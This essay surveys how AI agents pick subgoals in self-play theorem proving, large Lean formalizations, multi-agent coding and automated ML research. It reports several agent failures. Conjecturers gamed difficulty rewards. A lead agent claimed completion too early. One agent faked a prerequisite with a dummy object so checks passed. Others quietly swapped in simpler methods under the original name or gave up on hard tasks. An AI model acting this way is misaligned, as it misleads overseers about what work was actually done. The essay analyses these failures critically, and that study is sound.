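Training could improve the model's own choice of subgoals, which would reduce the need for a search program. In self-play, one model, the conjecturer, poses practice theorems and another, the solver, tries to prove them. Developers use self-play when the target theorems are too hard to learn from, because a solver that never finds a proof never gets a reward. The conjecturer's job is much like choosing a subgoal, since it has to find a theorem that is easy enough for the solver to prove and that helps it towards a harder one. However, a practice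 theorem only has to improve the solver and doesn't have to appear in the final proof.

Developers usually reward the conjecturer for theorems that the solver can prove, but not easily. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, a common reward is 1 − s, or zero if it never succeeds. Trivial and impossible theorems therefore earn nothing, but the reward doesn't depend on whether a theorem is useful. A lemma that would make the target provable and a pointless puzzle get the same reward if the solver proves each in two of eight attempts.

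Over a long run, the conjecturer can learn to write pointless problems because they are easier to produce. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed this in Lean. When they rewarded difficulty alone, more than 80% of the practice theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "P or Q", and the conclusions grew long and convoluted. Such a theorem can be hard only because the solver has to untangle it. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) models one kind of conjecturer as a random walk on a graph of theorems. The walk has no preferred direction, so it probably won't end up near the target unless something steers it there.

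The starting point of the walk matters too. According to Bailey and colleagues, STP, a 2025 system by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, bases its new statements on theorems the model has already proved. That keeps the statements close to what the model can prove but doesn't direct them towards anything unsolved.

### Rewards for relevance to an unsolved theorem

Bailey and colleagues made two changes. Their conjecturer sees one unsolved theorem at a time and has to pose a simpler one related to it. A third model, the guide, then scores how relevant the new theorem is and how cleanly it is stated:

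```
reward = (1 − s) · g
```

Here g is the guide's score, between 0 and 1. The reward is zero if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. Two theorems that the solver proves in two of eight attempts are equally difficult, but if the guide scores them 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0.675 and 0.075.

In one example, the unsolved theorem was about the sides of a triangle, and a full proof had to consider different orders of their lengths. Late in training, the conjecturer posed a version that assumed one particular order. QED's checker would reject a proof that covered only this kind of special case, but proving the special case is good practice.

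The experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and 3,323 target theorems, mostly from school and undergraduate mathematics. The method passed the level at which ordinary reinforcement learning was projected to stop improving in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, the model had solved more targets than a version almost a hundred times larger solved in four attempts per theorem. Its projected final success rate was 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the guide, or without the unsolved theorem in the prompt, the practice theorems degenerated and stopped helping.

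Bailey and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a language model can judge whether a subproblem is useful for reaching a goal. If so, it matters well beyond self-play, because an agent that picks its own subgoals needs the same judgement. But their results are only indirect evidence. They looked for bad theorems in a long trial run, then wrote instructions telling the guide to mark such theorems down, so some of the benefit may come from penalizing ugly statements. Nobody checked whether the theorems with the highest scores helped most.

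*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure a new theorem's usefulness without having a model rate it. The conjecturer gets a high reward if practice on the new theorem would shift the solver's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on a reference proof. Unsolved theorems have no reference proof, so the method uses theorems that the solver has already proved.

Because the reward favored similarity to the reference theorem, the conjecturer learned to copy it. By round 75, 96% of the eligible practice theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the reference brought this below 0.5%. The corrected method reached the same number of solved targets as training with a reward for difficulty alone, using 40% less computing time.

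By round 150, however, it had solved 2,031 of the same 3,323 targets, compared with 2,010 for difficulty alone. The difference is small, and each method had only one run. The reward for difficulty also held up better here than the collapse that Bailey and colleagues saw would suggest. The harm may appear only in longer runs, or basing each practice theorem on a solved one may delay it.

In both projects, the solver still ends up proving theorems that someone else has listed. Neither project tested whether a model trained this way would choose better subgoals on a project of its own. Someone could test the trained conjecturer, the natural candidate, by giving it an unsolved theorem from a real Lean project, letting an agent prove the lemmas the conjecturer proposes, and counting how many of them the final proof uses.

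## Depth on one theorem against coherence of the whole project

A search program working on a single theorem can ignore everything irrelevant to it, but an agent formalizing a textbook needs definitions that also suit theorems in chapters it hasn't reached. While the agent works on one hard proof, it isn't checking the rest of the project, and failed attempts fill its context window. If it often switches away to check the rest, it has to reread its files each time it comes back, and it may never finish the hard proofs.

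Urban ran into this conflict in his topology project and notes that people face it in large formalizations too. A few of his rules were meant to stop the agent from leaving hard theorems. The agent did stay with one hard theorem, the Tietze extension theorem, but it went about it the wrong way and lost hours.

### The long way to the Tietze theorem

The theorem extends a continuous function f from a closed set A to the whole space. The textbook builds the extension as an infinite sum. If f takes values between −1 and 1, there is a continuous function u1 on the whole space that differs from f by at most 2/3 on A. Approximating the remaining difference in the same way gives u2, and so on:

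```
|f − (u1 + u2 + ... + un)| ≤ (2/3)^n   on A
```

The infinite sum equals f on A. To show that the sum is continuous, the agent needed facts about uniform convergence that the book uses here without first proving them. In the formal project, those facts depended on complete metric spaces, which the book defines in section 43, after the Tietze theorem in section 35. Megalodon rejects a proof that uses anything defined later in the file.

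The agent followed the book's order and got stuck. It wrote out the terms of the infinite sum one at a time, from u2 to u12, instead of proving something about the sum itself. Twelve terms bring the error below 0.01, but the theorem needs an exact extension, which no finite number of terms provides. In 35 saved changes over almost four hours, the proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408. Urban estimates that about 6,000 lines don't help the final proof, though he says writing out the terms may have helped the agent understand the construction.

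Three changes before it finished u12, the agent tried the right remedy by moving the results about uniform limits to just before the Tietze theorem. Megalodon reported an unknown term, `complete_metric_space`, so the agent moved everything back and returned to writing terms. Soon after u12, it tried the move again with temporary stubs for two results that came later in the file, and the file compiled.

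The agent finished the main step on the evening of 4 January, after about 200 more changes. The proof has 10,369 lines and directly uses 36 definitions and 106 theorems. An unfinished version had about 9,000 lines, so the proof probably still contains most of the useless terms.

From Urban's account, the detour appears to have come before he ordered the agent to finish the theorem. The agent was already working as rules against easy work require. It stayed on a major theorem, its code compiled, and every new term made the error smaller. Its serious mistake was persisting without considering how the rest of the project was arranged. The dependency listing would not have helped much, because it records what a proof already uses, and this proof didn't yet use the missing results.

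A simple model gives an idea of how often an agent should stop to look at the whole project. Suppose a review takes s hours, the agent takes a wrong turn about once every M hours, and the next review always catches it. If the agent does a review after every k hours of work, the time it loses per hour of work is roughly

```
s/k + k/(2M),   which is smallest when k = √(2·s·M)
```

The first term is the time spent on reviews, and the second is the work wasted between a wrong turn and the next review. With 15-minute reviews and a wrong turn every 10 hours, the agent should review its work about every 2.2 hours, and it loses about 13 minutes per hour of work. It would lose about 32 minutes per hour with reviews every half hour, and about 26 with reviews every 8 hours. But these figures depend on the agent recognizing a wrong turn when it sees one. In the Tietze proof, the agent found the right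 remedy and dropped it after one error message.

### Compaction and lost work

An agent can also lose its overview when the harness shortens its record. Urban calls the results of this compaction "quite unpredictable". His agent also twice became unable to continue a session because the session file had grown too large, at about 252 MB on 26 December and at 351 MB on 2 January.

The usual advice is to keep the project's status in files and start new sessions often. Urban instead kept a long session because he liked how it behaved, and he twice reset it to a 65 MB copy from 18 December. After the second reset, the agent's conversation was two weeks older than its files. Urban reports that this worked quite well, which suggests the files held most of what the agent needed.

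An agent that misunderstands the history of its files can destroy a lot of work. When Urban's agent threw away 9,000 lines, it said it was "reverting to colleague baseline", which Urban found mysterious. The file shrank from 72,784 lines at backup 2600 to 68,936 at backup 2700, even though the agent kept writing in between. Urban doesn't say whether compaction caused the mistake, but his rules require an agent that resumes from a summary to reread the instruction file before editing anything.

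### Thirty thousand agents on one textbook

Another way to keep track of the whole project is to give that job to agents that aren't working on the proofs. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale use of this approach at Meta, in which Claude Opus 4.5 formalized in Lean a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics of more than 500 pages.

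Their first design had one supervising agent. For a short preprint about matrices, the supervisor wrote all the definitions and theorem statements, launched a prover for each theorem, and merged the proofs into a single file. The design couldn't handle anything much longer than a simple preprint or a book chapter because the supervisor's context was too limited.

They then copied the way software teams work. Each agent edits its own copy of the project and submits a small change. The change enters the shared version only if the project still compiles, nothing conflicts with other agents' changes, and two reviewers approve. One reviewer compares the formal statements with the book, and the other checks code quality.

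| Role | Task | Runs | Share of all text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketcher | Writes a chapter's definitions and theorem statements, with `sorry` for the proofs | 85 | Under 0.1% |
| Prover | Fills in missing proofs in one file | 8,704 | 30% |
| Maintainer | Works on one open issue, sometimes across many files | 6,467 | 54% |
| Reviewer (both kinds) | Approves a change, asks for revisions or rejects it | 13,602 | 6% |
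| Triage | Marks issues that other agents have already resolved | 550 | 3% |
| Scan | Looks for duplication, missing lemmas and other faults across the project | 307 | 5% |
| Progress | Checks the target list, to keep the agents from side issues | 331 | 1% |

The agents communicate through an issue tracker, a folder of short text files that each describe one job. A prover that finds a wrong definition can file an issue, which the program later gives to a maintainer. Gloeckle and colleagues started with only provers and added maintainers when they saw that many problems didn't belong to any single theorem.

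To avoid mistaking "activity for achievement", the experimenters set a fixed list of 340 targets, all important theorems and definitions that a language model had picked from the book. After one week and about 30,000 agent runs, the project had formalized all 340 in about 130,000 lines of Lean. The estimated cost was $100,000, or about $300 per target. The experimenters checked only some of the key statements themselves, so a few may not match the book.

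Only about 12% of the runs ended with a change in the shared version, and 16% ended with the agent reporting that something else blocked its task. The program put blocked tasks back in the queue without working out which ones had to be done first. Restarts, mostly due to early technical faults, cut off runs that accounted for more than half of all the text processed. Gloeckle and colleagues think that better scheduling and prompts could make the same approach three to ten times cheaper.

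### Rabbit holes and conflicting definitions

The agents also spent a lot of time on difficult work that nobody needed, which Gloeckle and colleagues call rabbit holes. The agents had instructions not to prove theorems that the book only mentions in passing or cites from elsewhere. But if a sketcher wrote such a theorem with a `sorry` and didn't mark it as cited, the program sent provers to fill the gap. One of these theorems was Kasteleyn's formula, which counts the ways to tile a rectangle with dominoes. To prove it, the agents began to develop a theory of matrices and graph algorithms, which took resources away from the targets.

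This is the opposite of the easy-first tendency, but it fits the idea that agents treat every `sorry` as a request. Here the harness itself treated gaps this way, assigning them without checking whether the project needed them filled. The target list measured progress but did not control which gaps the harness assigned. Later in the run, the experimenters changed the prompts, and the agents cleaned up much of the unneeded material.

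Agents working on separate chapters also duplicated each other's definitions. Three chapters each defined the same kind of partition (a way of writing a number as a sum). Agents then wrote a shared definition to replace them, and two chapters switched to it. The third had about 8,000 lines built on its own version, so the agents kept that version and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

The Bender–Knuth involution caused more trouble. This operation matches some entries of a table of numbers in pairs, then changes certain unmatched entries from k to k + 1 or back. The book takes five pages to define it. Two chapters defined it separately, and both definitions were wrong. One skipped the matching, and the other included it but changed the wrong entries.

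The provers proved the lemmas that held under the broken definitions. When a lemma was false, they left comments, filed issues and even gave counterexamples, but none looked across chapters for the cause. Like the agent that kept adding terms to the Tietze proof, they worked hard on a local problem whose cause was elsewhere. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that two of their own choices made this worse. The prompts stressed progress on proofs, and the reviewers resisted changes that would break existing results.

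When stricter coordination rules required agents to document every obstacle and next step, some turned into "LLM bureaucrats" that recorded why a distant issue blocked their work and did nothing more. With looser rules, agents took more initiative but duplicated more code. Gloeckle and colleagues recommend starting with loose rules, to make use of many agents at once, and tightening them as the project nears completion.

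The scan, triage and progress agents were meant to give an overview of the project, but they only partly did so because their instructions were too general to lead them to deep problems. A few times, the experimenters paused the run and had a separate agent report on every remaining target and what blocked it. After one such report, more runs succeeded. The experimenters decided when the project needed a closer look and which findings to pursue, though they didn't study the proofs and they call their own input negligible.

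### Large software projects

Programmers have reported the same conflict, and in one report a team of agents avoided hard work. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin, describes how hundreds of agents built a web browser at Cursor, which makes programming tools. In Lin's first design, all the agents had equal status. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file.

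A lock let only one agent at a time change the file, and some agents forgot to release it, so twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Lin removed the lock and had the system reject an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. The agents still "avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead", and the project went for long periods without progress.

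In a longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin adds that the agents were avoiding conflict with one another. This suggests another cause of easy-first behaviour. Hard tasks usually require changes to many files, which are more likely to conflict with other agents' work. An agent could therefore choose small tasks to avoid conflicts, even if it has no preference for easy ones. Lin gives no counts, so it's hard to say how strong the effect was.

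He tried several ways of assigning responsibility. In one, a single lead agent planned, supervised and reviewed everything, but it began to pause at random, do the work itself and claim completion too early. In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can pass parts of the goal to subplanners. Workers complete one task each and send back a note with their results and concerns. This lets workers concentrate, but they can't judge whether their tasks matter, so the planners have to.

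The planners depend in turn on their instructions. When Lin told the system to implement the browser's specifications, agents went deep into obscure, rarely used features. He also warns that a list of specific tasks makes agents neglect whatever isn't on it. An agent given a list of target theorems for a textbook could likewise prove them all and leave the surrounding definitions in poor shape.

Lin and the Meta group required different levels of consistency in the shared version. Lin found that if every change had to be perfect, one small error could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it, so he allowed a small, steady number of errors and recommends a final clean-up. Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta required the shared version to compile at all times, and their single queue for changes became a bottleneck. Some agents gave up after repeated conflicts and filed new issues,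 which brought in still more agents. Allowing some errors could also work for proofs, since `sorry` already lets other work continue while a proof is missing. It would be risky for definitions, because a mistake in one can invalidate everything built on it.

The browser reached more than a million lines in about a week. Lin says it was never meant for outside use. Gloeckle and colleagues mention accusations that it relied heavily on existing open-source projects, and Lin concedes that the agents used some libraries they could have written themselves.

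The agents in another project had a much clearer overall test. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can run. In nearly 2,000 sessions, for about $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The compiler has gaps, and Gloeckle and colleagues note criticism that it relied on the existing compiler GCC for one part of a working Linux system.

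*Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* quotes Carlini as wanting the tests to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Any agent could run the compiler to see whether the whole program worked. A proof assistant provides no equivalent check on a whole textbook, because it accepts three definitions of the same object, or a wrong definition, as long as each is well formed. Even with a good test, someone still has to attend to the design. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, an experienced compiler designer, was generally impressed by the code but concluded that design and stewardship matter more once agents do the implementation.

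### Whole research papers

A research paper states its main theorems, but its proofs often skip steps or contain mistakes. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used agents running GPT-5.5 to formalize the main results of two papers on Erdős problems. They kept the entire plan in one Lean file, where every lemma has a formal statement, an ordinary-language version and a list of the lemmas its proof uses.

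One agent writes the plan, and another checks that the main theorems match the paper. The program then gives workers the unproved lemmas whose prerequisites are already proved. A worker first looks for errors in its lemma's statement and tries counterexamples that are quick to check. If it finds no problem, it tries to prove the lemma. It can add helper lemmas just before its own, but it can't change the formal statement or anything else in the plan. A fourth agent, the refiner, repairs the plan when workers report faults.

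These limits keep a worker's mistake from spreading. In three runs, 135 changes by workers entered the shared file without conflict. The system proved 258 lemmas and theorems, including all seven target theorems, for about $1,070 at list prices.

Most of the repairs concerned a few hard results. In the largest run, the refiner reopened one lemma in ten separate rounds. It first packed several results into one item, then broke four finished proofs when it separated the results again to match the paper. Over the whole run it discarded 12 complete proofs because the plan around them had changed. Discarding them made the plan more coherent, but Urban's rule against throwing away useful work would have discouraged it.

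Adding agents didn't speed up the hard parts much. The largest run took 71 hours of agent time, and its longest chain of dependent steps took 41. Even with unlimited agents, the run could have been only about 1.7 times as fast as one agent doing the same work without a break. A textbook with hundreds of fairly separate theorems gains far more from a large team.

An earlier version of the system spent about twelve days on one of the papers and proved none of its four main theorems. This version differed from the later one in two ways. Its refiner couldn't read the paper, so it invented material that the paper's proof never used. Its workers could also declare a lemma impossible if they expected the proof to exceed a certain length, and they used this rule as an excuse to stop. Zhang and colleagues changed both features and conclude that both changes were necessary. Because they made the changes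 together, the comparison can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system that works in the opposite order. Theo first proves a theorem from the statements of its lemmas and only then proves the lemmas, so it finds out early if one of them is too weak. The coordinating agent writes no proofs itself, which leaves its context window free for strategy, and it can return to an earlier stage when a definition causes problems. Running mostly on Claude Opus 4.8, Theo formalized the main theorems it targeted in seven papers, though five of the seven needed one to three assumptions beyond Lean's own.

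Both groups tried to formalize OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which uses number theory that Mathlib lacks. Zhang and colleagues forbid unproved assumptions in the final file, so their planning agent put a dummy object in place of the number system the proof needed. The file passed every automatic check but did not prove the intended result, and the run stalled. Theo stated two theorems from earlier literature as labelled assumptions and proved the rest in 14,831 lines. A strict rule against assumptions can therefore lead an agent to fake a prerequisite, which is harder to notice than a declared assumption.

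### Measures of depth and coherence

Line counts measure neither depth nor coherence. The topology and combinatorics projects each produced about 130,000 lines in their main runs, but only the combinatorics project completed its target list. The longest proof in the topology project was long partly because of a mistaken approach.

The best simple measure of depth is the share of target theorems with no gap in their own proof or in anything they rely on. For coherence, Zhang and colleagues reject any lemma that no later result uses. Suppose a project tries both proofs of the theorem about primes and finishes with Euclid's:

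```
every number above 1 has a prime divisor ----+

+--> some prime is larger than n
a prime that divides n! + 1 exceeds n -------+

no two Fermat numbers share a prime factor        (unused)
```

The Fermat lemma is true, but the target doesn't need it, so one of the three lemmas is unused. A supervisor could treat a rising share of unused lemmas as a sign that agents have drifted into work the target doesn't need. Agents could get around this check by labelling a lemma a theorem, because the check counts every theorem as a target. The check can also be too strict for a textbook, where people may want a general lemma that no theorem in the book uses.

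A supervisor needs several measures, since each one misses something:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targets with no gap beneath them | Hard theorems that agents keep postponing | Weakened statements |
| Share of lemmas that no target uses | Side projects | Useless steps inside one proof, such as the extra Tietze terms |
| Number of definitions for the same concept | Duplication between chapters | A single wrong definition |
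| Finished proofs that later changes broke | An unstable plan | Faults that nobody has tried to repair |
| Open targets in each section | Neglected chapters | Sections that look finished but don't fit together |

A program can calculate most of these measures from the files, but someone has to compare the statements with the source. Improving one measure can also worsen another. For example, if agents avoid breaking any finished proof, they may keep a bad definition for too long.

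No two of these projects gave the same material to the same model, so their costs can be compared only roughly. Urban paid about $100 by subscription for two weeks of work by one agent, though a tool estimated totals of up to $2,576 at list prices. Using one agent is slower, and nothing corrects its wrong turns until it notices them or a person steps in. The Meta project finished its book in a week but spent far more money, much of it on failed runs and coordination. When planners give workers narrow tasks, as in Lin's browser, the workers don't judge whether a task is worth doing. Zhang and colleagues' fixed statements keep workers from damaging each other's results, but a worker that finds a wrong statement has to wait for the refiner to correct it.

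## Choosing subtasks in research without a proof checker

In all of these formalization projects, a proof assistant could reject an unfinished proof. An agent that runs experiments has no such program. It has to choose questions, experiments and analyses, judge when each one is finished, and decide whether the result matters. It also has no equivalent of `sorry` to show where work is missing, so a paper can look complete without its most important comparison.

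Some research tasks have an automatic score, such as a model's accuracy on a fixed test. A program can confirm that the score went up, but not that a higher score answers the research question.

### Easy substitutes in an invented project

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new training method reduces forgetting. Models that learn a series of tasks tend to get worse at the earlier ones. A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. The new method replays the examples the model has forgotten most, instead of random ones. The agent plans to train models with each method on 20 tasks in a row, then compare their accuracy on the early tasks. Each training run takes 6 hours on one GPU.

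| Planned step | Easy substitute | Why the result no longer answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the new method with random replay | Tune the learning rate of random replay | Accuracy may rise, but nobody has tested the new method |
| Train on 20 tasks | Train on 2 tasks | The models forget so little that both methods score 98% |
| Measure how far the model has forgotten each example | Replay the oldest examples | This is a different method under the same name |
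| Repeat every run many times | Run each method once | Chance alone could explain the difference |
| Measure accuracy on the early tasks | Measure the error on the latest training data | That error can fall while the model forgets |

Every substitute is quicker than the planned step and still produces a real number. Using one is not necessarily dishonest. A trial on two tasks is a sensible way to find bugs, and does harm only if the agent bases its conclusion on it.

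The number of runs is the easiest thing to cut. Suppose the new method really improves accuracy by d = 1.5 points, and identical runs vary with a standard deviation of s = 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the agent needs about this many runs of each method:

```
n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s/d)² ≈ 28
```

The larger experiment takes 56 runs, or 336 GPU-hours. Five runs of each method take 60 GPU-hours but would detect the improvement only about 22% of the time. An agent that drops the method if the smaller experiment doesn't detect the improvement will drop a good method almost four times out of five.

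### Two research questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was whether you can split a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become inaccurate because new data differ from the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced, and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate GPU budget. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

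The agents ran hundreds of experiments and overcame all but one of the technical obstacles themselves. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, and the authors found these early ideas reasonable and close to their own. This order matches the rule of testing the riskiest part of a project first. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and ended up with whatever weaker idea was left.

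The agent on the personality question planned to spend 36 to 48 hours on three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent on the detector question rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

Six failed experiments can be very weak evidence against the ideas they test if the experiments are poor. Suppose each of six ideas has an independent 30% chance of being good, which gives an 88% chance that at least one is good. Each idea is tested with an experiment like the small one above, which detects a good idea 22% of the time and passes a bad one 2.5% of the time. If all six fail, the chance that at least one idea is good is still 83%. If the experiments detected a good idea 80% of the time, six failures would lower that chance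 to 40%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how sensitive the agent's own tests were. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, called its conclusion "a huge leap". He also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work. So the agent was probably right about its own attempts and wrong to generalize from them.

The agents also used substitutes in their data and measurements. To find out whether training had made a model more cheerful, one agent mainly counted words from a list of cheerful words. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, pointed out that this may be circular, because training on cheerful text will raise the count anyway. The other agent mostly altered its tables to imitate changes in the data. Near the end, it tested its own detector on real changes, and the score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing.

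Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, so a shortage of resources doesn't explain these choices. Kirgis and colleagues had seen too little exploration in pilot runs. They therefore barred the agents from writing the paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but the agents still settled on an approach too early.

In a repeat of the detector experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and had little left to test its best candidate on a larger scale. It did find a dataset with real changes to work on, but its paper made no new contribution either.

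Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing, which gave them some reason to turn a failed search into a negative result. They didn't, however, hide or misrepresent experiments to support a more attractive claim.

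### Simpler methods under the same name

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an agent that replaced the method itself. Trehan and Chopra tried to take four machine-learning ideas from proposal to finished paper, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 for most of the experiments. These models are much older than those in the NeurIPS experiment. Three of the four attempts failed.

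One of the failed projects was meant to combine a model of an uncertain environment with a tree search that looks ahead at possible actions. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of its steps. Claude treated the delay as a fault in the method and rewrote the program around a simpler, standard technique without the tree search, though the project kept its old name. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift and saw some form of it in all three failed projects.

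A separate evaluation agent noticed that the name no longer fitted and that the test couldn't have answered the question anyway. The experiment used a simple game in which the player crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and the player almost never fell in with either the new method or the older one. This is the same fault as training on 2 tasks instead of 20. The research agent had also run the experiment only once.

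In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found similar substitutions on a larger scale. They took five machine-learning papers from 2025 and kept the data, scoring programs and older methods, but removed each paper's new method. An agent running GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 per run to invent a method that beat the older ones, and it succeeded in one of 15 runs. It often drifted into tuning settings even when the results suggested the whole approach had to change.

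One of the papers concerned tokenization for articles about materials. The original researchers had collected thousands of documents to build a new dataset, but the agent always wrote text-matching rules instead. This looks like a preference for the easier subtask, although an agent with 12 hours may have had good reason not to collect documents.

Garikaparthi and colleagues then tested whether poor ideas were the main problem by telling the agent the core idea of the missing method. The hinted runs with usable scores still scored below the older methods, and the researchers conclude that the agent's weakness was more in execution than in ideas. In one case, the agent understood the idea, but the part of its program that should have generated new training data never produced any.

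The tokenization task is a partial exception. The agent reached 83% of the original researchers' score with the hint and 49% in its best run without it, while the older method reached about 99%. A better idea may have helped, but each task had only one or two runs with a hint, and two of the three tokenization runs without a hint produced no score on the main subtask.

### Convergence on similar ideas

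Agents with a free choice of method tend to choose the same one. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs of the ResearchGym task on forgetting, and in every run the agent combined a small set of added weights with a penalty for changing the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The agents gave their methods different names, such as SACL and CoSiLoRA, which made the methods look more varied than they were. Agents converged in much the same way on the other four tasks. All the agents started from the same code for the older methods, which may have led them to the same idea.

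The largest set of choices comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Anthropic. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models. The ten kinds of behaviour included deception and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Five agents worked on each kind at the same time. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

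The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The five agents read the same literature survey and could see one another's results, so their agreement is less surprising than the agreement among the separate ResearchGym runs.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could widen the search, using jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. They sorted the methods into eight families and measured diversity in each stretch of 11 successive methods:

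```
diversity = −(p1·log2 p1 + p2·log2 p2 + ... + p8·log2 p8)
```

Each p is the share of methods from one family. The maximum is 3 bits, when all eight families are equally common. Teams whose five agents each started from a different researcher's idea began at 1.9 bits, while teams with one shared idea began at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, about the value when 10 of 11 methods belong to one family.

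Convergence didn't seem to hurt these agents. Their scores kept rising while diversity stayed flat or fell slightly, and on two of the ten behaviours they switched to another family of methods when it did better. Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that a language model rated as novel. The winning methods were then more unusual than the researchers' own ideas and scored at least as well. In a broader audit of the models' behaviour, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

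It is less risky for agents to converge on one family of methods when they have a reliable score, because they can see when those methods stop working. On an open question without such a score, convergence can waste most of a large team's work. If 20 agents try 20 independent ideas, each with a 10% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 88%, but it may be little more than 10% if they all try versions of the same idea.

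### Starting directions, search trees and human checkpoints

One obvious remedy is to have an experienced researcher choose the starting point. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. They gave each idea to an agent in a new run, with instructions to implement it faithfully, improve it, and abandon it only after a fair try. These 30 runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On all seven behaviours for which people had suggested ideas, the agents' best method also beat the best human one. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and taking the best of roughly 150 attempts exaggerates the agents' result.

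People chose the ten behaviours, the tests, the models and the time limits, and the agents chose only the training method, so Chen and colleagues' suggestion that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers seems too broad. The choices the agents were allowed to make mattered much more than where they started. On sycophancy, agents that could use only ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while agents free to choose their method closed 26%. Each figure comes from a single run, though the difference is large.

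Another option is tree search over experiments, in which a program keeps many versions of an experiment and picks which one to extend next. Kirgis and colleagues mention AI Scientist-v2, a 2025 system that works this way. Three of its papers entered blind review at a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested AI Scientist-v2 and another tree-search system on ResearchGym, and both did poorly.

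A search of this kind depends on the score that ranks its branches. In the invented project on forgetting, the version with two tasks finishes first and scores 98%. If the version with 20 tasks scores 74%, a search that compares raw accuracy will rank the two-task substitute higher. The program would have to compare the two methods under the same conditions, which someone would first have to specify.

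Criticism from other models doesn't reliably bring an agent back to the important question. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had their own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults human reviewers later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good the AI reviewers were, because those reviewers saw only bad papers and may reject everything.

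Chen and colleagues used a stricter check that might prevent implementation drift. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change this description after seeing the results. A separate model compared the description with the program and rejected any important difference, much as QED compares a proof with the original problem. This check would stop an agent from replaying the oldest examples and reporting that it had replayed the most forgotten ones, but it wouldn't stop the agent from proposing the easier method in the first place. Chen and colleagues didn't run the system without the check to measure its effect.

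People are still the most common check on an agent's work. Trehan and Chopra chose which ideas to pursue and stopped most failed experiments themselves, although they had built an agent to decide what to do after a failure. In the one project that succeeded, it took a person to notice that some of the output was degenerate. They recommend preparing several hypotheses for each idea and checking code before running it, but they didn't test these measures separately.

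*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google workbench designed for mathematicians to work interactively with agents on open-ended research, from forming ideas and searching the literature to proving theorems. In early tests, it helped researchers solve open problems and find new directions. In May 2026 it also scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. That was a record at the time, though newer models have since passed it. Other people chose those problems, so the score isn't evidence that working with a mathematician leads agents to better questions.

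### Safety research and what is easy to measure

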